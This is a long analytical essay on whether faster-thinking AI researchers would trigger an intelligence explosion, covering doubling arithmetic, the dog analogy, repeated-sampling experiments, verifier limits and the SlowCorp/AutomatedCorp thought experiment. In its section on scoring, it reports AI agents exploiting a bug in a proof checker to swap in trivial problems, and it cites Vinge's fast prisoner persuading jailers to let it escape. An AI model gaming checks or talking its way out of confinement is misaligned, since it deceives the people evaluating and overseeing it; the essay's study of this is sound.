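An example from physics shows how much a small delay can matter. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron gave rise to 1.0006 new ones on average. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the slow breakdown of fission products. Yudkowsky (2013) explains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the neutron level doubled every two minutes, but would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same multiplication and no late neutrons. He doesn't offer the reactor as evidence about AI,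 but he reserves the word "explosion" for an AI that can reinvest its gains quickly, by rewriting its software or acquiring existing computers, "without the need to build new chip factories first".

### When each doubling is harder than the last

Now leave out the factory and suppose that each doubling needs k times the work of the one before. The designers have k times as much to do and are twice as fast, so each interval is k/2 times as long as the last. If k is below 2, the intervals add up to

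2/(1 − k/2) = 4/(2 − k) years

and if k is 2 or more, the sum is infinite.

| Work per doubling, compared with the last (k) | First four doublings, in years | Limit date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.15 | 2, 1.15, 0.66, 0.38 | 4.7 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | none |
| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 | none |

When k is 2, the extra speed exactly cancels the extra difficulty. Above 2, the doublings come more and more slowly, as Hanson had suggested they might. Yudkowsky's email was therefore wrong to claim that recursive Moore's law could outrun any task "no matter *how* it scales up". His 2008 argument about temporary obstacles is stronger. If chip research gets stuck for ten subjective years, designers running at 64 times human speed get past the obstacle in eight weeks, provided they need only thought to solve it.

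Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad cites this decline in research productivity against the singularity hypothesis. It also gives a rough estimate of k. At that pace, density doubles about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, and an eighteenfold rise spread evenly over those doublings gives a k of about 1.14. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports the same decline as 6.8% a year, which gives 1.15. With that value, rising difficulty delays the limit date by only about eight months if the researchers' speed doubles along with the chips, even though the same decline makes a runaway look unlikely with human researchers.

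However, Bloom and colleagues counted people working in parallel, which is a weak guide to how much work one fast mind would have to do. Because of the parallelization penalty, eighteen times as many people probably did less than eighteen times as much work. If they did only four times as much, the work needed per doubling rose fourfold and k is about 1.07, which favors the speed explosion.

A head count also doesn't show the order in which the work had to be done. One project might use 1,000 researcher-years on independent tests, while another uses the same amount on a long chain of problems, each depending on the answer to the last. Extra people would help greatly with the independent tests but hardly at all with the chain. A faster mind would help with both if the steps consist of thinking, but they may not. According to the blog Nintil, Bloom and colleagues calculate what progress costs,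 for example in research and development spending. That spending also covers laboratories and equipment, which a faster mind would not speed up.

William Kitchen (1996), another participant in the email exchange, raised a problem that points toward a higher k. Chip designers had been getting better software and more colleagues all along, so past doublings did not come from a fixed amount of intelligence. He thought intelligent machines might shorten the doubling time but expected it to stay constant. If better tools did make designers more productive, chip research became harder than the eighteenfold figure suggests. But for k to reach 2, the work would have had to grow about three-million-fold over 21.5 doublings, which would mean that tools had made each researcher some 165,000 times as productive. Computers have surely helped chip designers more than Yudkowsky's guess of a month or so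 per doubling implies, but not enough to bring k up to 2.

### Chips have stopped getting much faster

So k is probably well below 2. The assumption that each generation of chips doubles the speed of the minds that run on it is more doubtful. Moore's law counts transistors, Bloom and colleagues measured density, and clock speeds have stagnated, as the time chamber essay pointed out. Leitl (1996) had already objected to Yudkowsky's email, arguing that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising.

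This changes the condition for a runaway. If g is the factor by which one generation of chips speeds up the designers, the intervals shrink only if g is greater than k. With k at 1.15, chips that made the designers 41% faster each time would still lead to a limit date, but after nearly 11 years instead of 4.7. If the designers became only 10% faster each time, each generation would take longer than the one before, and if all the improvement went into density, there would be no speed explosion.

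Yudkowsky recognized this difficulty but assumed it would not arise for brain emulations. A brain does a vast number of things at once, so an emulation could run faster on more processors until every part had its own. Companies can similarly speed up present AI systems somewhat by dividing a model's calculations among several chips. But the gain is limited because the chips must exchange results, and a language model normally has to finish one piece of text before starting the next.

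The quantity of computing power has grown much faster than chip speed. Genewein and colleagues give yearly growth factors for better hardware and higher spending that multiply to nearly four. If that growth mostly goes to running more copies, then Solomonoff's model of a growing research community fits the facts better than the speed explosion that Chalmers attributes to him, and the number of parallel researchers is a more suitable measure. Solomonoff thought that one large machine would use extra capacity better than separate researchers could, because its parts could share everything they knew, while people have to put their ideas into words.

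### How fast AI systems work now

The four-year calculation also assumes that the AI designers start at human speed. Their writing speed gives a rough idea of whether they would. A language model that writes 50 words a second produces text about 20 times as fast as a person speaks. But many models write out long reasoning before they answer. If a model needs ten words of reasoning where a person would need one, it is only about twice as fast.

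Finished work is a better test of speed. The 500,000-line translation that Genewein and colleagues list took under two weeks, which is about 25 lines a minute, day and night. No programmer could type that much, let alone check it. But this is the rate for the whole project, and many agents working in parallel could reach it even if none were especially fast.

Falling prices aren't a clear sign of speed either. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023. Cheaper answers don't necessarily arrive sooner, though the same budget buys more of them.

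If AI designers started at 20 times human speed, they would finish two years of design work in about five weeks and then wait half a year for the factory to make the chips. Manufacturing would take more than four-fifths of even the first generation's cycle, so speeding up the designers further could shorten that cycle by at most a sixth. Better software avoids this particular wait because a company can install it on chips it already owns.

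## The fast-thinking dog, and how far extra time can replace better thinking

Extra subjective time helps a mind only if longer thought brings it closer to an answer, and for some minds and some problems it won't. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) argued that "a faster thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess", in response to people who expect runaway self-improvement because silicon is much faster than the brain.

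Walsh adapted the dog from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), in which the computer scientist and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" at very high speed would add up to any human insight. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running faster "weak superhumanity" and a mind of a better kind "strong superhumanity". He thought even the weak kind would be formidable. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, and had little doubt that after some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would talk them into an escape.

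Vinge's dog shows that speed doesn't turn one kind of mind into another, but speed could still do a lot for a mind that can already make progress. If a mind makes λ advances on a problem per subjective year, then at s times human speed it makes λs advances per calendar year. For the dog at the chessboard, λ is presumably zero, so no value of s helps. For people working on AI, λ is small but above zero, since they have made advances. A premise of the stall argument is that the AI designs as well as they do, so the AI's λ must also be above zero. The dog analogy can therefore support the claim that a human-level mind could never design a better one, but not the claim that it would need as long as people do.

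Vinge added in an aside that the result might be different if the dog mind were "cleverly rewired" before the speedup. AI researchers are attempting this kind of rewiring, so even the dog's case depends on whether the dog or anyone else knows how to do it.

### Whether the dog could learn

In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy doubts that the dog's λ is zero. Trainers have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and teachers with new methods and more time have taught complex skills to people whom others had given up on. He suggests that a dog might play a decent game of chess after thousands of years of training. He responds to the objection that dogs lack the necessary brain structures by citing people who are missing much of their brain but function almost normally. He concludes that the argument is speculation until somebody speeds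 up an accurate simulation of a dog.

This is fair as a complaint about evidence, though his own examples do little to support his view. A person with a damaged brain still has a human brain, which developed from human genes and learned among people. Yampolskiy also compares the dog to the Intel 286, an old processor that is too slow to recognize live speech but could do so if sped up. But the faster processor succeeds because a programmer has already written the speech recognition software. A dog has no chess program to run, and the dispute is about whether a faster brain could acquire one.

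He is more convincing when he notes that most intelligence tests have time limits, so a faster mind would score higher. Hall likewise thinks some of the difference in IQ between people is a difference in speed. But extra time raises a score only on questions the person could eventually answer. Hall adds that people generally credit Newton and Einstein with seeing things that ordinary people couldn't have seen however long they took. If this is right, a smaller version of the dog's problem exists among humans, and an AI that matches an average researcher may have a λ of zero on some problems that the best researcher would solve.

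### Whether people have passed a threshold

Another reply is that the dog would fail, but people are not like the dog. On this view, a mind above a certain threshold can learn anything learnable, given enough time and suitable tools, and people are above this threshold while dogs are not. Hall calls the threshold "universality", by analogy with computers. Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, so a slow computer can do everything a fast one can but takes longer. A universal learner would be able to improve itself without limit.

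Hall's main evidence that something like this happened is the contrast between people and our nearest relatives. Chimpanzees have almost the same genes as we do, yet there are only about 100,000 of them, roughly the number of humans born every eight hours. Neanderthals are an even closer comparison. Their brains were about 10% larger than ours, but by Hall's account their technology stayed essentially constant for 100,000 years. These nearly human minds had far longer than the fast dog's thousand years, and they seem to have produced very little.

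A long period without progress does not prove that a mind is below the threshold. Our own species also spent most of its existence without farming or writing, and it later built computers without any known change in the brain to account for them. Large populations and a growing store of knowledge evidently matter a great deal, which supports the "tools" half of the reply more than the "time" half. Hall thinks the average individual may fall just short of universality, and he bases his argument on the scientific community.

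A person with pencil and paper could carry out any computation, a point Yampolskiy reports in a formal version known as the Church–Turing thesis. This would make the human level special, because a mind that can carry out any computation can be surpassed only in speed and memory. But following a program is much easier than finding one. A patient person could work through a chess program by hand and play its moves without understanding them, provided someone else had written the program.

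Even if people are universal in Hall's sense, "eventually" may be a long way off, and the pace of progress depends on how well a mind guesses where to look. A mind with no better idea could try every possible computer program in order of length. There are 2ⁿ programs of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the work, and running a million times faster extends the search by only 20 bits. Genewein and colleagues note a similar difficulty in the theory of ideal learners, where brute-force approximations to the theoretical maximum of intelligence improve with more computing, but linear improvement takes very rapidly growing amounts of it.

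Walsh rejects the threshold. We are the only animals able to design intelligent machines, but he argues that to conclude we are therefore intelligent enough to start a runaway is to assume what the argument was meant to prove. He also thinks that people confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. He pointed out in 2016 that deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, had not improved itself, and that each improvement had taken human researchers hard work.

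These are good reasons not to infer a runaway just because we can build AI, but they don't make the dog a good analogy. Dogs have designed nothing, whereas people have designed systems that write software, prove theorems and, as Genewein and colleagues observe, already contribute somewhat to AI research by making coding faster. This difference matters because a thousandfold speedup only helps a mind that can already make some progress, however slowly.

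### What more search buys in board games

How much speed is worth when λ is above zero is partly a matter of measurement, and board games are the simplest place to start. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and a Go player about 250. A program that examines every line of play has to consider b^d positions to look d moves ahead, where b is the number of moves available each time. With N positions' worth of computing it therefore sees

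d = log N / log b

moves ahead. A millionfold increase in N adds only 3.9 moves in chess and 2.5 in Go.

A better search method helps more than extra computing. A program can skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice, which in ideal conditions cuts the effective b in chess from 35 to about 6, its square root. The program can then search twice as deep with the same computing. If it examined a billion positions, it would look nearly 12 moves ahead instead of 6, and exhaustive search would need a billion times as much computing to look that far. Genewein and colleagues stress that brute-force search fails even in chess, and that the large gains have come from searching more efficiently.

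Results show a similar pattern. In chess, Go and the simpler board game Hex, exponentially more computing has bought roughly linear gains in playing strength, usually measured as an Elo rating. If one player is rated D points above another, the formula for the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Suppose each doubling of thinking time adds 50 points to a player's rating. A thousand times as much thinking is about ten doublings, or 500 points, so the player would score 95% against its former self. A million times as much would add 1,000 points and raise the score to 99.7%.

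Whether this is a small return depends on the scale. Walsh remarks that exponential growth looks linear when measured in logarithms, and the Elo scale is logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of winning by ten. Gains that look linear in points are therefore exponential in odds. Neither scale measures how much better an AI must think to find the next improvement in AI, so the board games are better evidence that extra time brings diminishing returns than of how large those returns would be in research.

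Training can also replace thinking. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, used a neural network to suggest promising moves and a search to examine them. The search usually found better moves than the network had suggested. Training then taught the network to predict what the search would find, so the next search started from better suggestions and the program didn't have to repeat the same thinking in every game. This is useful when similar positions recur. A research problem needs solving only once, so training helps with research by teaching skills that carry over to the next problem.

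Current language models also perform better when given more time to think. But Genewein and colleagues report that the gains are fairly limited and soon level off as the models use more computing. They doubt that this kind of extra thinking alone would take an AI from human level to superintelligence.

### Many tries by a weaker model

Researchers can measure the trade between time and quality in language models quite directly, by giving a weak model many tries at a problem and a strong model only one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large Language Monkeys*, using models that are now long out of date. One of their tests was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported in software projects, with automatic tests that check each fix.

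The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems in one try. Given 250 tries, it produced at least one repair that passed the tests on 56% of them. The best single-try system of the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43%. Extra tries could also cost less than one try by a stronger model. With the same supporting software, five tries by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one try by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

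These figures also show how unevenly the tries help. If every problem had offered a 15.9% chance of success each time, 250 tries would have solved practically all of them. In fact 44% resisted every try, so the chance on most of those was probably around 1% or less. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved, c, often follows the curve

c ≈ exp(a·kᵇ)

where k is the number of tries and a and b are constants fitted to the data. A curve through just the two DeepSeek results would reach 70% after about 2,600 tries and 80% after about 24,000. This is a long extrapolation from two points, but it illustrates the price: each further tenfold increase in tries buys less than the last.

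| Model and task | Fewer tries | More tries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, software repairs | 15.9% (1 try) | 56% (250) |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Eight Pythia models, programming contests | 0% (1) | 0% (10,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mathematics, with a perfect checker | 82.9% (100) | 98.4% (10,000) |
| The same model and task, with the best method for choosing an answer unaided | 40.5% (100) | 41.4% (10,000) |

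The Pythia models are the closest example here to Walsh's dog. They solved none of the programming problems, even with ten thousand tries at each, while Gemma-2B, also a small and weak model, went from solving almost none to solving 7.1%. Repetition helps a model enormously, but only if the model can sometimes solve the problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models failed because they had seen less code in training. If so, more training could have supplied the knowledge they lacked, which makes their handicap less permanent than the dog's.

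Another of their results gives a rough idea of how many extra tries can make up for a weaker model. They plotted success against the number of tries, with tries on a logarithmic scale, for several models from the same family. The curves had much the same shape but started at different points. Moving a curve sideways on a logarithmic scale multiplies the number of tries by a constant, so within a family, a weaker model needed roughly a fixed multiple of a better model's tries to match its success.

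How far extra time can make up for weaker thinking depends on the kind of work. When Llama-3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) were given equal amounts of computing to spend on answers, the smaller model solved more mathematics problems by making more tries, but the larger one nearly always did better on programming contests.

The experiment leaves out an important advantage of time, because each try started without any information from the failed ones. A person who had failed 249 times would know a good deal about what doesn't work, so independent tries probably understate what a single persistent mind could do. They resemble many copies working without communicating, so they don't show what copies would gain or lose by cooperating.

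### The need for a checker

The last two rows of the table show the difference between producing a correct answer and being able to pick it out. After 10,000 tries, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had produced the correct answer to 126 of the 128 mathematics problems, but someone who didn't know the answers would still have had to choose among them. Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer and using a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. The better method chose correctly on 53 problems, or 41.4%. Increasing the number of tries from 100 to 10,000 had raised that figure by less than one percentage point.

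With the software repairs, automatic tests did the picking. Even tests make mistakes, though, and Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that those mistakes set a ceiling which no amount of computing removes. The reasoning is short. Suppose a try at some problem is right with probability p, and wrong but able to pass the tests with probability f. If right answers always pass, and the model keeps trying until something does, then its final answer is right with probability

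p / (p + f)

The number of tries doesn't appear in this formula, so if p is 1% and f is 2%, the answer is right one time in three, however fast the model works. A stronger model that is right half the time on its first try will always be more accurate.

On two common sets of programming exercises, Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models were also more prone to such false passes. They concluded that no number of tries would let a weak enough model match a single try by a strong one. When they counted the harm done by wrong answers, the best number of tries was often below ten. The benefit probably runs out this early because a model soon gets passing answers to the easy problems, so most later tries go to hard ones, where a passing answer is more likely to be wrong.

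AI results from 2025 and 2026 are far more advanced than these exercises, but checking still matters. The recent results that Genewein and colleagues list include AI-evolved algorithms that multiply matrices faster, nearly a thousand security flaws that AI found and validated in the Linux operating system, and a Lean proof of a conjecture about quantum computers. A computer can time an algorithm, test whether an attack works, and check a Lean proof. But they describe AI-written refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a major conjecture about how hard certain problems are, as only "candidate" refutations. However fast a mind produces candidates, if people have to read them, human reading speed determines how soon anyone can rely on them.

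AI research falls between these cases. A researcher can check a proposed change to a training method by training a model with it and measuring the result, which is much better than having no way to check. But this test takes compute, and a change that works in a small model may not work in a large one. Experiments in which agents try to improve AI training depend heavily on how good this test is.

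### When the score stops measuring the goal

Genewein and colleagues believe that checking whether each new AI system is more capable in general may become one of the main obstacles to recursive self-improvement. They call this the "Evaluation Problem". The process needs fast, detailed feedback that remains reliable once the systems exceed human ability, and nobody knows how to provide it. They warn that the process may stall or degenerate without such feedback.

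A powerful search will find whatever scores well, including errors in the scoring, so false passes are more dangerous than if they were merely random. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organizers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish anyone.

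Speed makes this worse in one respect. If each try has a small chance f of exploiting a flaw, the chance that at least one of k tries does so is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With f at one in 10,000, that chance is about 1% for a hundred tries and nearly 100% for 100,000. A test good enough for a human team may therefore be useless for a team of the same quality that makes a thousand times as many attempts. On the other hand, the agents who objected had noticed the fraud themselves. Paglieri and colleagues think these agents could have contained it if they had been able to sanction the cheats or call in the experimenters.

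Genewein and colleagues suggest two partial solutions. AI systems could generate new tests automatically, for instance by having one system set problems for another, but it is unclear how to make a manageable set of these tests measure general intelligence. Researchers could instead judge systems by open-ended achievements such as scientific progress. These are harder to fake but rare, so the feedback would be slow and noisy, and a fast research team would spend much of its subjective time not knowing whether it had improved anything.

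The problem should be milder for an AI "no better than its human designers" than for a superhuman one, since people can still judge its work. But people are too slow to judge much of it, so the AI would have to do most of the checking, and the quality of its judgment would matter at least as much as the quality of its ideas.

### Thinking fast and learning slowly

People also get better at their work with practice, and extra time helps a mind more if it learns as it works. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, an essay about recursive self-improvement (RSI) on the forum GreaterWrong, argues that present methods produce AI that reasons very fast but learns slowly. It estimates that language models write 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people. But they gain deep new skills only when a company trains the next model, which takes weeks or months.

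At 100 times human speed, a model that waits one month for its successor has more than eight subjective years to think. A person who spent eight years on research might go from student to expert, while the model would keep much the same underlying skills, apart from what it could look up or keep in its notes. In the earlier notation, a person's λ rises with experience and the model's stays nearly flat, so even a model that equaled a human researcher on the first day would fall behind one who had the same number of subjective years.

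The model learns slowly relative to its own thinking, but quickly in calendar time compared with people. Hall points out that people take years to grow up and about another decade to become expert in a field. A two-month round of training is very quick by that standard, and every copy of the new model has the new skills immediately.

According to the essay, faster thinking would do little to shorten the rounds, because most of the wait is for computers to finish training. If human decisions take up one week of a ten-week round, an AI that made them instantly would shorten it by only a tenth, as Amdahl's law implies. A company also can't use smaller models that train faster if those are too weak to do the research. The essay concludes that early AIs able to improve AI without human help might not be much better than humanity at inventing a better way to learn. In its slowest scenario, major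 acceleration doesn't begin until robots have built enough factories to multiply computing capacity by about 1,000, between 2044 and 2050.

The essay presents this as an outer limit, not the most likely course, and in the discussion below it the author gives a 50% chance that AI takes off by 2032. Even as a limit, it depends on debatable assumptions. A thousand times as many chips would make each round a thousand times shorter only if training divided almost perfectly among them, and Genewein and colleagues note that moving data between chips can already take up much of the training time. This would make the slow scenario even slower. The essay also gives little weight to what a model can learn without retraining. Genewein and colleagues describe a "cultural" kind of self-improvement, in which AIs produce papers, proofs and software tools that later work can build on. People made most of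 their recent progress this way, while their brains hardly changed, and AIs with fixed skills could presumably make some progress this way too.

How much they could do is uncertain, since Genewein and colleagues also list learning on the job among the abilities that present systems still lack. But "human quality" clearly isn't a single level. A model could match people at proposing ideas, be worse at recognizing the good ones, and fall further behind with each subjective year for lack of practice. Running such a model faster gives it more ideas and more time to check them, but most of its learning still has to wait for the next training run.

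## Three imaginary AI companies with the same compute and different workforces

A company that automated its AI research would have many fast minds sharing one stock of chips for their experiments. Nobody has seen such a company, so it is hard to say how quickly it would improve its AI. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland (2025) ask how badly a company would do if its staff were much slower, fewer and less able than usual, and argue that the reverse change should help about as much. The guesses in the post are those of Greenblatt, its main author.

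### The companies and the inference

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. The other two companies have the same total compute, but SlowCorp has far less labor and AutomatedCorp has far more. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others, assuming a 50-week year. An H100-year is the compute that one H100 chip provides by running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
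|---|---|---|---|
| Time for AI research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company's after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Total labor, in researcher-years | 16 | 4,000 | 10 million |
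| H100 chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company that runs 200,000 AI researchers at 50 times human speed for one calendar year, which they experience as 50 years. The company has 10 million chips, but these are counted as 200,000 because they seem to run 50 times more slowly to the researchers.

Greenblatt took the speed and the number of copies from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the near future of AI, and says his own estimates are similar. The factor of 50 includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock, and some gain from better coordination and from handing easy tasks to weaker models. So in an hour of work, the copies would think at most about 17 times as fast as a person.

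Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, about five weeks, to match all the algorithmic progress SlowCorp makes. If so, more labor and better researchers make NormalCorp at least ten times as fast as SlowCorp. AutomatedCorp improves on NormalCorp in the same two ways, and has 50 times NormalCorp's staff, while NormalCorp has only five times SlowCorp's. So AutomatedCorp should be at least roughly 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times.

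Someone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp can consistently expect little from AutomatedCorp. But anyone who thinks slow, mediocre staff would cripple a company, while fast, excellent staff would hardly help it, has to explain why improving the workforce stops helping much so close to the present level.

The speed-up applies only to algorithms. Overall AI progress also depends on more compute and data, so it would speed up by less than 20 times. Greenblatt still finds it hard to see how a company with a research speed-up above 20 times could make less than three years' worth of overall progress in one year, provided it reaches that speed-up before 2032 and nothing outside the company holds it back.

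### Changing one thing at a time

AutomatedCorp's researchers are faster, more numerous and better on average than NormalCorp's. None of them surpasses the best human, but NormalCorp employs perhaps only a fifth of the 1,000 best people in the world, and most of its staff are typical technology workers. The example therefore fits "no better than its human designers" only if those designers are the very best humans.

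Greenblatt and Lifland don't estimate what would happen if the company changed only the speed, keeping 4,000 researchers of the same mixed quality and giving them 50 subjective years. The comparison with SlowCorp doesn't provide an estimate either, because SlowCorp has fewer and less talented researchers as well as less time.

They are more explicit about numbers. Economists often represent the parallelization penalty with an exponent α between 0 and 1, so that n times as many workers do n^α times as much work. Greenblatt and Lifland assume, in effect, that α is 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp and only 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp:

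5^0.7 ≈ 3.1

50^0.3 ≈ 3.2

Adding 196,000 researchers thus speeds AutomatedCorp up by about the same factor as lacking 3,200 slows SlowCorp down. With α at 0.7 throughout, the added researchers would have multiplied the work by 15. In the discussion below *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one participant said 0.4 was around the harshest penalty they had heard of, so 0.3 is a cautious choice. It might still be too generous if only so many researchers can usefully work at once. Another participant thought a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and so preferred the estimate of 10 to that of 20. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that the copies think differently enough to find the best ideas between them.

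*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Tom Davidson, 2025) cites a small survey about the effect of researcher quality alone. Eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. The median guess was 6 times. Eight guesses are thin evidence, and NormalCorp would presumably gain less than that because it already has some top people. But if quality matters anywhere near this much, it could account for a large part of AutomatedCorp's advantage.

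As a rough calculation, suppose the gains from quality and from labor multiply, and that the gain from labor is (50 × 3.2)^b, where b is below 1 because compute stays fixed. If b is chosen to make the total 20, the other factors contribute as follows.

| Gain from quality | Gain from speed alone | Gain from number alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 2 times |
| 2 times | 5.9 times | 1.7 times |
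| 6 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |

If the total were 10 instead of 20, speed alone would contribute a factor of 5.9, 3.4 or 1.5. The thought experiment gives no reason to prefer one row over another. It supports a large gain from copying and speeding up the world's best researchers, but it is also compatible with a fairly modest gain from doing the same with average researchers.

Quality may also be uneven. One participant doubted that AI agents would be good at stepping outside the accepted framing of a problem. Someone pointed out in reply that this rejects the premise that the agents match the best people. The same person conceded, however, that the first AIs able to automate all the research might do so through speed, wide knowledge and narrow skills, while remaining less flexible thinkers. A company staffed by such AIs would get less than the full benefit of quality shown in the table.

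### Whether gains should mirror losses

The inference from SlowCorp to AutomatedCorp works best if progress rises with a fixed power of research labor, because multiplying labor by 100 then has the same proportional effect from any starting point. Greenblatt and Lifland consider several reasons why increasing labor might have a smaller proportional effect than reducing it.

A week is an awkward length for a project because people need time to get started and to switch between tasks, so a year may be worth much more than 50 separate weeks. Greenblatt suggests allowing SlowCorp two weeks to compensate. He says 50 years might likewise be worth more than 50 separate years, but he expects cutting a year to a week to be more damaging than cutting 50 years to one.

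The two changes also affect the best researchers differently. SlowCorp loses everyone above the median, while AutomatedCorp raises everyone else to the level of the best researchers without making the best any better. If a company depends mainly on a few brilliant people to choose its direction, losing them would hurt it much more than adding thousands like them would help. Greenblatt could have made the two changes match by giving AutomatedCorp some researchers beyond the human range. He chose not to, partly because he thinks early automation is more likely to produce many AIs at the level of the best humans than a few far above it.

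The most general worry is that companies already balance labor against compute, so adding much more labor might help little. Similarly, a farm with 100 times less water grows much less wheat, but 100 times more water on the same land hardly helps. Greenblatt doubts this matters much, because the compute used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network of the early 2010s, and 2025. If labor and compute had to stay in a narrow proportion, he argues, that growth should have left one of them nearly useless. He also thinks present staffing isn't a natural optimum, because companies effectively can't pay to get much faster or much better people.

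Greenblatt imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do, whose AI researchers are only as good as our median ones, and who have about as much compute as we have. To them, our NormalCorp looks much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. They too could argue, wrongly, that faster and better researchers would make little difference. He concludes that if we can't tell whether we are in the aliens' position, we should expect roughly equal gains from the step up to NormalCorp and the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp.

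But researchers may be able to tell how much they would gain from faster thinking by looking at how they spend their time. Suppose human researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments. If they thought 50 times more slowly, each project would take 25.5 times as long. If they thought 50 times faster, Amdahl's law implies that the time would fall by only 49%. The aliens, who think at the slower speed, would notice that they spent 98% of their working time thinking and could conclude that they had a lot to gain from speed. The human researchers would notice that they spent half of theirs waiting, which limits their gain. Slower thinking can therefore cause a huge loss even when faster thinking would bring only a small gain.

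Greenblatt accepts such evidence in principle, but doubts that anyone could analyze it reliably without experiments that vary the amount of labor. His doubt is reasonable, because faster researchers could rearrange their work to wait less. The time sheets show how people do research now, which is an imperfect guide to how AutomatedCorp would do it.

Davidson proposed another test when Greenblatt raised an earlier version of the aliens argument in a comment on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. The aliens would have more compute than they had time to use, so they would hardly ask for more. Human researchers do ask for more, which suggests that experiments already limit their progress. Davidson conceded that the aliens could still use extra compute to search automatically through many designs, or to run every experiment at large scale. Evolution produced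 intelligence with almost no thinking and a great deal of trial and error. He called the aliens probably the strongest argument against the version of the compute objection he was defending, though not a decisive one.

### Methods that fit the present ratio of labor to compute

The objection that seems most damaging to the figure of 10 came from a participant in the discussion who asked what SlowCorp would do with 625,000 chips per researcher. It couldn't do ordinary large training runs, because they take longer than a week. Its staff would presumably spend their time testing settings on enormous models. The participant argued that current methods of AI development suit the current ratio of labor to compute, and that a company can't change them overnight. Compute did grow ten-million-fold, but over years in which the whole field adapted.

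If SlowCorp had developed in a world with little labor and abundant compute, its training runs would use far more chips at once and finish in a day, and software would choose most of the settings. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but much faster than the SlowCorp most readers imagine. SlowCorp is therefore held back both by having little labor and by using methods that don't suit its situation. AutomatedCorp has plenty of labor, but it too would start with methods designed for a different ratio of labor to compute. It would have plenty of time to fix them, since at 50 times human speed, a subjective year spent reorganizing takes about a week.

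The fairer comparison is therefore with the well-adapted SlowCorp, but the participant admitted having no idea how that company would do. Greenblatt's slow aliens are similar, since they have presumably always had this ratio and would have built their methods around it. But nobody has an intuition about how fast their AI progresses, so the thought experiment doesn't yield a numerical estimate.

Another participant saw a similar problem with the hardware. Because chips have to exchange data during training, 500 million of them for a week are less useful than 200,000 for 50 years. This participant proposed giving every company the same 200,000 chips for 50 years and letting SlowCorp's staff work only 200 hours in that time, about four hours a year. Long experiments could then run while the staff were away. The participant thought this SlowCorp would do a lot better than the original, though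 still much worse than AutomatedCorp.

Greenblatt had already asked readers to ignore such differences. In the table, AutomatedCorp seems able to train one model for five years on 50,000 chips. It would actually have to do this in a tenth of a calendar year on 2.5 million chips, which is possible only if the training can be split well enough among them. His request is reasonable, since AutomatedCorp's chips run no faster than NormalCorp's. But the participant found that the hardware still influenced the intuition, and other readers may be affected without noticing.

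The version with four hours a year better captures the difference between a fast mind and a slow one, which is how much each can think between experiments. Another participant preferred to describe the whole comparison this way, and tentatively expected sharply diminishing returns to thinking longer about an experiment's design. If that is right, the 50-fold increase in speed helps considerably less than it first appears to, even setting aside hardware and habits.

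### Whether large experiments are the real limit

Davidson's main objection was that Greenblatt had answered the wrong version of the compute argument. Compute grew enormously after AlexNet, but so did the models that companies wanted to improve. What may be scarce is experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Davidson suggests counting an experiment as near-frontier if it uses 1% as much compute as the largest run. If a company has total compute C and its largest run uses F, the number of near-frontier experiments it could carry out is

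E = 100 × C / F

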